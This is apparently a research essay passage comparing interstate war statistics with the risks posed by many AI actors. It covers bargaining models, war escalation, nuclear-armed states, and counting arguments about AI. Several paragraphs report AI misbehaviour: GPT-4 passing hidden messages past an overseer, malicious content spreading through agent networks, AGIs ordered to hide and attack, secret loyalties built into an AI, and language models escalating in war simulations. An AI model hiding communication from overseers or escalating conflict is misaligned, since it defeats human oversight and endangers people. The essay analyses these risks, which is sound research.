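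If A fights B alone, the policy ends up at either 0 or 20. A loses 10 points on average, plus the 5-point cost of war, so it will attack rather than accept any policy above 15. If C fights A alone, it loses 50 points on average, plus a 32-point cost of war, so it will attack rather than accept any policy below 18. No policy satisfies both states. If a mediator proposes 20, A attacks B. C stays out, because joining would raise its expected loss from 90 points to 92.

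Without C, A and B could have settled peacefully on any policy from 0 to 15.

Now suppose that war costs C only 25 points. C would join a war between A and B, so A would fight both and lose 45 points on average. A therefore accepts any policy up to 45, while C accepts any policy from 25 upwards. B prefers anything between 25 and 45 to war, so all three can agree. Peace between A and B now depends on C's willingness to fight, which a study of that pair alone would miss.

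Gallop also finds cases in which the threat to join fails and all three states fight. Disagreement may become more likely as more states take part, because each has more possible targets. A settlement between two states has to be better than two possible attacks, one by each side. With three states there are six possible attacks, and with ten there are 90.

In the data, 15% of disputes with more than two participants became wars, compared with 2% of those between two states. This is weak evidence for the model, because disputes that are already close to war may be more likely to draw in other states.

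The model covers only disputes over a shared policy, such as Iran's nuclear programme. If three fully informed states each want as much of something as possible, they can always find a division that all of them prefer to war. The result may therefore not apply to a three-way contest for land, and territorial disputes are the kind most likely to become wars.

Gallop extends the model to formal alliances by assuming that two allies are more effective together than their separate strengths would suggest. A small advantage changes little, but a very large one makes the dispute work like a contest between two sides, and peace is always possible. Gallop therefore expects closer military ties to make wars rarer but add participants to those that occur. The ten-actor example shows the same trade-off, which also fits Jackson and Nei's view that denser alliances deterred attacks after 1950.

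### How wars grow

The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 soldiers, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) considers three explanations for such differences: large wars could start with heavier fighting, last longer or become more intense over time.

They followed battle deaths from year to year in civil and interstate wars between 1946 and 2008. If a war kills x people in one year, the number in the next year is

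next year's deaths = λ × x

Fighting escalates when λ is above 1 and dies down when it is below 1. Each additional year of war carries about a 10% risk that the yearly death toll will roughly double, and a 1% risk that it will rise at least tenfold. A war with 2,000 deaths a year would kill 6,000 people in three years. If the toll rose tenfold in the second year and stayed there, the total would be 42,000.

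Simulations with realistic starting sizes and durations but no escalation produced too few large interstate wars. Adding escalation brought the simulated sizes close to the historical record, including the heavy tail of very large wars that Clauset had described. Large civil wars tended to die down, but large interstate wars were as likely to escalate further as to become less intense.

Evidence on how interstate wars escalate is limited. Clauset and colleagues had only 97 year-to-year changes from 18 wars to study, so they had to use the pattern of escalation from civil wars. The version of their model that best matched the record also assumed that interstate wars start 20 times as large as civil wars and escalate twice as fast. It shows that escalation could produce wars as large as the world wars, but other versions of the model also fit the record.

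The study measures deaths and does not record when new states entered a war. Clauset and colleagues suggest that interstate wars can keep growing partly because alliances and geography bring in more states, as happened in 1914. Testing this would require separate counts of the deaths added by new participants and those added by heavier fighting among the original ones.

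## Do counting arguments about many AI actors survive this evidence?

The history of war between states gives little reason to expect wars among AI actors to increase as fast as the number of pairs of actors. But it doesn't rule this out. Many pairs of states stay at peace partly because the states are far apart or small, and distance and size may matter less to AI actors. An AI actor here means a government, company or AI system that controls advanced AI and can decide for itself to attack another such actor.

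### Who argues from numbers?

Few writers on AI make the counting argument in its strict form. Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, comes closest. Herd supposes that researchers have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI do what its developers or users want. More and more people then control an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each AGI follows orders and can improve itself. Any of these people could order their AGI to hide, build up its strength and attack, and whoever does this first probably wins.

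Herd compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others, although all would be better off if nobody did. This one is played only once, by N players, "and N increasing". Herd thinks we could survive a handful of such AIs under a few governments, though not indefinitely, and notes that the nuclear standoff has had only nine participants.

This argument is about numbers but not about pairs. The attacker aims to defeat everyone at once, so the danger depends on how many owners might attack. If each has an independent 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the chance that at least one does is

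1 − 0.99^N

or about 3% with 3 owners, 10% with 10 and 40% with 50.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on how AI agents interact than on how many pairs they form, but it cites research in which chaotic behaviour became the norm as the number of learning agents increased. In a chaotic system, tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes, which makes the system harder to predict but not necessarily more prone to war.

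Their definition of conflict is also much broader than war. It covers any case in which agents with different goals fail to cooperate and so leave someone worse off than necessary. In one set of tests, language models shared a fishery, a pasture and a limit on pollution. Even the best models exhausted the resource in nearly half of cases, which counts as conflict under this definition although no model attacked another.

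*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) predicts that rivals will sabotage any state's bid to dominate the world through AI, either by cyberattack or by bombing its data centres. It compares the resulting deterrence to nuclear deterrence. It also argues for keeping AI that could serve as a weapon away from rogue actors. On this view, the type of actor matters at least as much as the number of actors.

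### The case for several actors

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by the research organisation Forethought, makes the clearest case against reducing the number of actors. It concludes, with great uncertainty, that merging all Western projects into one would probably do more harm than good. The merged project would have no competitors with the expertise to expose misconduct. A small group could more easily build secret loyalties into the project's AI and use them to seize power.

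Several projects would be under more pressure to race each other and neglect safety. Forethought thinks regulation could limit this, and that competition might also push companies to make safer products and inspect each other's systems.

Counting pairs overstates how much merging the Western AI projects would reduce the risk of war. Three Western projects and one Chinese project form six pairs, and merging the Western ones leaves one pair, so the risk would fall by five-sixths if every pair were equally dangerous. But the Western projects were never likely to go to war with each other, and their three pairs with the Chinese project all belonged to the same rivalry between states. Merging them could even make that rivalry worse, since Forethought expects China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the merged project's AI.

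Proposals to leave only one project also differ in how they would do so. *Towards mutually assured cooperation* favours a shared programme under international oversight, because a state that feared permanent subordination might attack before a rival's AI became decisive. Others want the first project with a safe AGI to shut down the rest by force. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* calls the arguments for this flawed and says the idea harms the institutions that adopt it.

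### Accidents and misuse

Some dangers increase with the number of actors rather than the number of pairs, even if no actor fights another. Each additional project is another chance that someone loses control of an AI or uses it to make a biological weapon. Herd's formula can also be used to calculate these risks. Forethought adds that opportunities for theft depend partly on the number of projects, since each has its own security systems, and partly on their total size, since each employee and building is a potential weak point.

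The same arithmetic can favour more actors. Suppose each AGI has an independent 10% chance of sharing human values. A single AGI then gives a 10% chance of a good result. With ten, the chance that at least one shares our values rises to 65%, but at least one almost certainly does not. Whether ten are safer than one therefore depends on whether a well-behaved AGI can contain a badly behaved one. It probably can't if attack is much easier than defence.

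### When is a copy a separate actor?

Developers can copy an AI as often as their computers allow, and Hammond and colleagues expect millions of copies of the same model. A thousand copies form 499,500 pairs. But copies that all work for one company towards the same goal are no more separate actors than the soldiers in an army are.

Copies with different owners are harder to classify. Two companies that use the same underlying model may have opposing interests, but their AIs share the same flaws and may find it easier to cooperate. An AI that faces a near-copy of itself might reason that the other will make the same choice, so cooperating is better for both. Hammond and colleagues also describe an experiment in which GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another AI undetected 26% of the time. The success rate rose when the two shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked.

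A count of AI actors should therefore start by counting independent decision-makers. Fifty companies that rent the same three models might behave like 50 actors in a trade dispute but like three when a model has a fault, because every company renting that model would share the fault.

### Three, ten and fifty actors

The table shows how sensitive the result is to the choice of scaling exponent and is not a forecast. It starts from an invented figure of 0.03 expected wars a year among three actors, or one every 33 years.

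| Expected wars a year | 3 actors (3 pairs) | 10 actors (45 pairs) | 50 actors (1,225 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth with pairs | 0.03 | 0.45 | 12.25 |
| Growth with actors | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| No growth | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With 50 actors, the highest figure is about 400 times the lowest. The record of states suggests a figure in between. The exponent of about 1.3 for disputes would give 1.2 conflicts a year, and the exponent of about 0.15 for wars would give 0.05.

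Twelve and a quarter wars a year is more than 20 times the worldwide rate in Clauset's list. Each of the 50 actors would enter a new war about every two years. States could hardly sustain this, partly because a government can't give its full attention to 49 rivals. An AI actor might be less limited, since it could assign a copy of itself to each rival, though the copies would compete for the same computing power.

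If a single war would be a catastrophe, it matters less whether the number of wars grows with the number of pairs or the number of actors. If wars start at random at the rates in the table, the chance of at least one war among 50 actors within ten years is above 99% in both cases, compared with 26% if the number of actors makes no difference.

### Does every pair have a reason to fight?

Many pairs of AI actors would have as little to fight about as Bolivia and Nepal. A company that uses AI to run hospitals in Norway has no quarrel with one that does the same in Brazil. If most new actors also have little to fight about with each other or with existing actors, the average risk of conflict per pair will fall as the number of actors rises, as it did for states.

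The exception is a world in which any actor could take control of everything. Every actor would then have a reason to fear every other, whatever business it is in. Herd's argument depends on this assumption, which is the main reason to think that new pairs of AI actors could be as dangerous as old ones.

The risk may also depend on which AI the actors use. Hammond and colleagues report an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of language models played a cooperation game over many generations, with later models inheriting successful strategies. Claude groups cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. These were older models in a simple game, so the percentages are weak evidence about war, but they are a reason to doubt that every pair of actors carries the same risk.

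### Reach without borders

Distance protects AI actors less than it protects states, because a cyberattack can reach a distant target as easily as a nearby one. If each pair of actors within reach of each other had a 1% yearly chance of war, 50 actors that could all attack one another would form 1,225 pairs and average 12.25 wars a year. If they could attack only across land borders, at most 144 pairs would be within reach, and the average would be at most 1.44. Hammond and colleagues also expect networks of AI agents to be larger and more densely connected than the human networks they replace.

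Reach matters less if war also requires a territorial dispute. AI actors might instead compete for chips, electricity or customers, which are easier to buy or share than disputed land.

A cyberattack also falls far short of a war, since it may steal data or shut down a data centre without killing anyone. Physical attacks still require missiles, aircraft or people on the spot, which few companies have. Digital reach could therefore make minor clashes grow with the number of pairs, while wars continue to depend on the few actors with armed forces. Disputes between states similarly multiplied while wars did not.

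### Do small actors matter?

If 50 actors share the computing power that three had before, each has 6% as much as one of the original three. As with states, dividing a fixed total should add fewer wars than the number of pairs suggests.

This holds only if an actor needs to be large to do serious harm. Herd thinks it is easier to cause explosions than to stop them, which would let a small actor threaten a large one. A commenter on *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* replies that biotechnology comes closest to favouring attack so heavily, and doubts that other fields do. If so, small actors add little danger outside biotechnology, but if Herd is right, size offers no protection and the exponent moves back towards 2.

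It also matters how far extra resources can make up for lower intelligence. In *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, Tyre imagines an air battle between two AIs, one 50% smarter than the other, and asks how many extra drones the less intelligent one would need to compensate. If the answer is a few, wealth and industry still decide wars, and several actors could hold each other in check. If no realistic number would be enough, the leading AI could defeat all the others, and the number of pairs among the weaker actors would hardly matter.

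### Shared flaws

AI actors are probably less independent of each other than states are. Hammond and colleagues expect a few models to power many AI agents, because the best models are expensive to train. A flaw in one model could then affect many actors at once.

Suppose that 50 actors each have a different model, and that each model has a 1% yearly chance of a fault that makes its owner's AI attack someone. The chance of at least one attack in a year is about 40%. If the actors instead share five models, with ten actors using each, the chance falls to about 5%, but any fault sets off ten attackers at once. The expected number of attackers is 0.5 a year in both cases. As in the earlier example of ten actors at war, dependence means that fewer years have an attack, but those years have more attackers.

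Faults can also spread from one AI to another, which a model that treats each pair as a separate risk leaves out. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, a single malicious image spread through a network of up to a million AI agents in their ordinary exchanges. The number of steps needed to compromise the whole network grew only with the logarithm of its size. If the number of infected agents doubled at each step, a million would take about 20 steps.

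### The danger of joining

New states fought more around the time of their independence. AI actors may face a similar danger just before they become powerful, because that is a rival's last chance to stop them. The sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe is aimed at this stage.

Nuclear programmes have often provoked such attacks. The introduction to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than ten military strikes and notes that many of the targeted programmes were officially peaceful and under international inspection. Israel, for example, bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal 2009) also finds that states with nuclear weapons programmes are more prone to international crises.

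The danger that rivals will attack newcomers depends on the number of newcomers, not the number of pairs, and passes once the newcomers are established. If rivals attack 5% of newcomers, a rise from 10 actors to 50 adds 40 newcomers and leads to two attacks in total, whether the rise takes one year or twenty. A reactor takes years to build and is hard to hide, but a new AI actor could appear as soon as someone steals a trained model and finds the computers to run it. That would give rivals less time to attack but more reason to do so on suspicion alone.

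### Nine nuclear powers and 36 pairs

Nuclear-armed states are the closest precedent for a small group of actors that can do each other catastrophic harm. There are nine (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea), and they form 36 pairs.

The best-known clashes between nuclear-armed states were between the Soviet Union and China in 1969, India and Pakistan in 1999, 2019 and 2025, and China and India in 2020. Only the 1999 fighting, in the Kargil district of Kashmir, is usually classed as a war. All five were between neighbours with a disputed border. More distant pairs have fought in secret or on a small scale, as when Soviet pilots fought Americans in the Korean War and Israelis over Egypt in 1970.

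Four of the five best-known clashes came after 1998, when there were more nuclear-armed pairs than before. But three of those four were between India and Pakistan, which had already fought three wars before either tested a nuclear device. Their tests increased the number of nuclear-armed pairs without creating a new rivalry.

The record is too short to give a reliable rate. Pairs of nuclear-armed states add up to roughly 1,600 years of observation by 2026, counting each state from its first nuclear test and Israel from 1967. One war in that time is a rate of about 0.0006 per pair per year, close to the average for all pairs of states between 1820 and 1959. But because this estimate rests on a single war, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a fortieth of the estimate to more than five times as high.

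This uncertainty helps explain why researchers disagree so widely. Earlier work suggested that two nuclear-armed states were about 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. A reduction that large would lower the average pair's pre-1960 rate to one war every five billion years. Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, use methods they consider more appropriate and find no significant difference. Nuclear weapons may still have an effect, since even a large reduction would be hard to detect with so few wars.

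Bell and Miller find more low-level conflict, but not more war, when only one state in a pair has nuclear weapons. They think this is because states expand their interests after they get the bomb. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, finds this result less robust than they claimed. The result depends heavily on including every pair of states and on pooling very different pairs in one analysis, problems that also affect research on war in general.

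The stability–instability paradox holds that two states that can both survive a nuclear attack and strike back have little to gain from starting a nuclear war, so they may feel safer fighting a limited one. The model in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) fits this idea, because conventional war becomes much less likely in the model when one side has an incentive to strike first with nuclear weapons. Goldsmith and a co-author studied three pairs of states before and after they acquired nuclear weapons and found only limited support for the paradox.

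Rivals can also fight through others. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan, 2026) finds that nuclear-armed pairs of states are significantly more likely to engage in indirect conflict. If AI actors armed or hired others to fight for them, a count of direct wars between AI actors could miss that violence.

Data on international crises separate two steps that the counting argument combines:

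wars = number of pairs × crises per pair × share of crises that become wars

Beardsley and Asal find that nuclear weapons have little effect on how often crises occur, but that opponents of nuclear-armed states are more reluctant to use violence. A crisis is also less likely to become a war as the number of nuclear-armed participants rises. More nuclear powers could therefore mean more crises but a smaller share that become wars. Nobody can tell from this record which effect would be stronger with 50 nuclear powers, because there have never been more than about nine.

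### Where the comparison with states breaks down

Unlike states, most AI actors have a government above them. Two companies in the same country share courts and police, and their government can cut off their electricity. If governments keep this control, a war between AI actors would usually be a war between the states behind them, so the relevant number would still be the number of states. AI actors would be more like states if AI systems escaped control or companies became too powerful to regulate.

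The number of AI actors could also fall to one. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government without intending to. No state has come close to absorbing all the others since 1816, so the interstate record has no equivalent. A low rate of war after such a takeover would not mean that the competition leading up to it had been safe.

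AI actors may also bargain differently. An AI might let rivals read its code, or it might make a promise that it can't break. Both would reduce the uncertainty and mistrust that lead states to war. Hammond and colleagues point out that the ability to make binding commitments also makes threats more credible. The Soviet Union built a system to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated, and a mistaken signal in such a system could start a war nobody wanted.

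AI systems can also act much faster than governments, which usually have days to reconsider in a crisis. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the American stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes as trading algorithms exploited and worsened a market imbalance. A yearly risk estimated from governments' behaviour may be far too low for systems that can exchange thousands of moves before a person notices.

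Simulations offer some direct evidence about AI, but none yet about the effect of the number of actors. In an experiment by Rivera and others that Hammond and colleagues describe, AI agents controlled simulated nations. All five language models tested showed some form of escalation, even from a neutral start and with peaceful options available. Every run had eight nations, and therefore 28 pairs, so the experiment could not show whether escalation depends on the number of actors.
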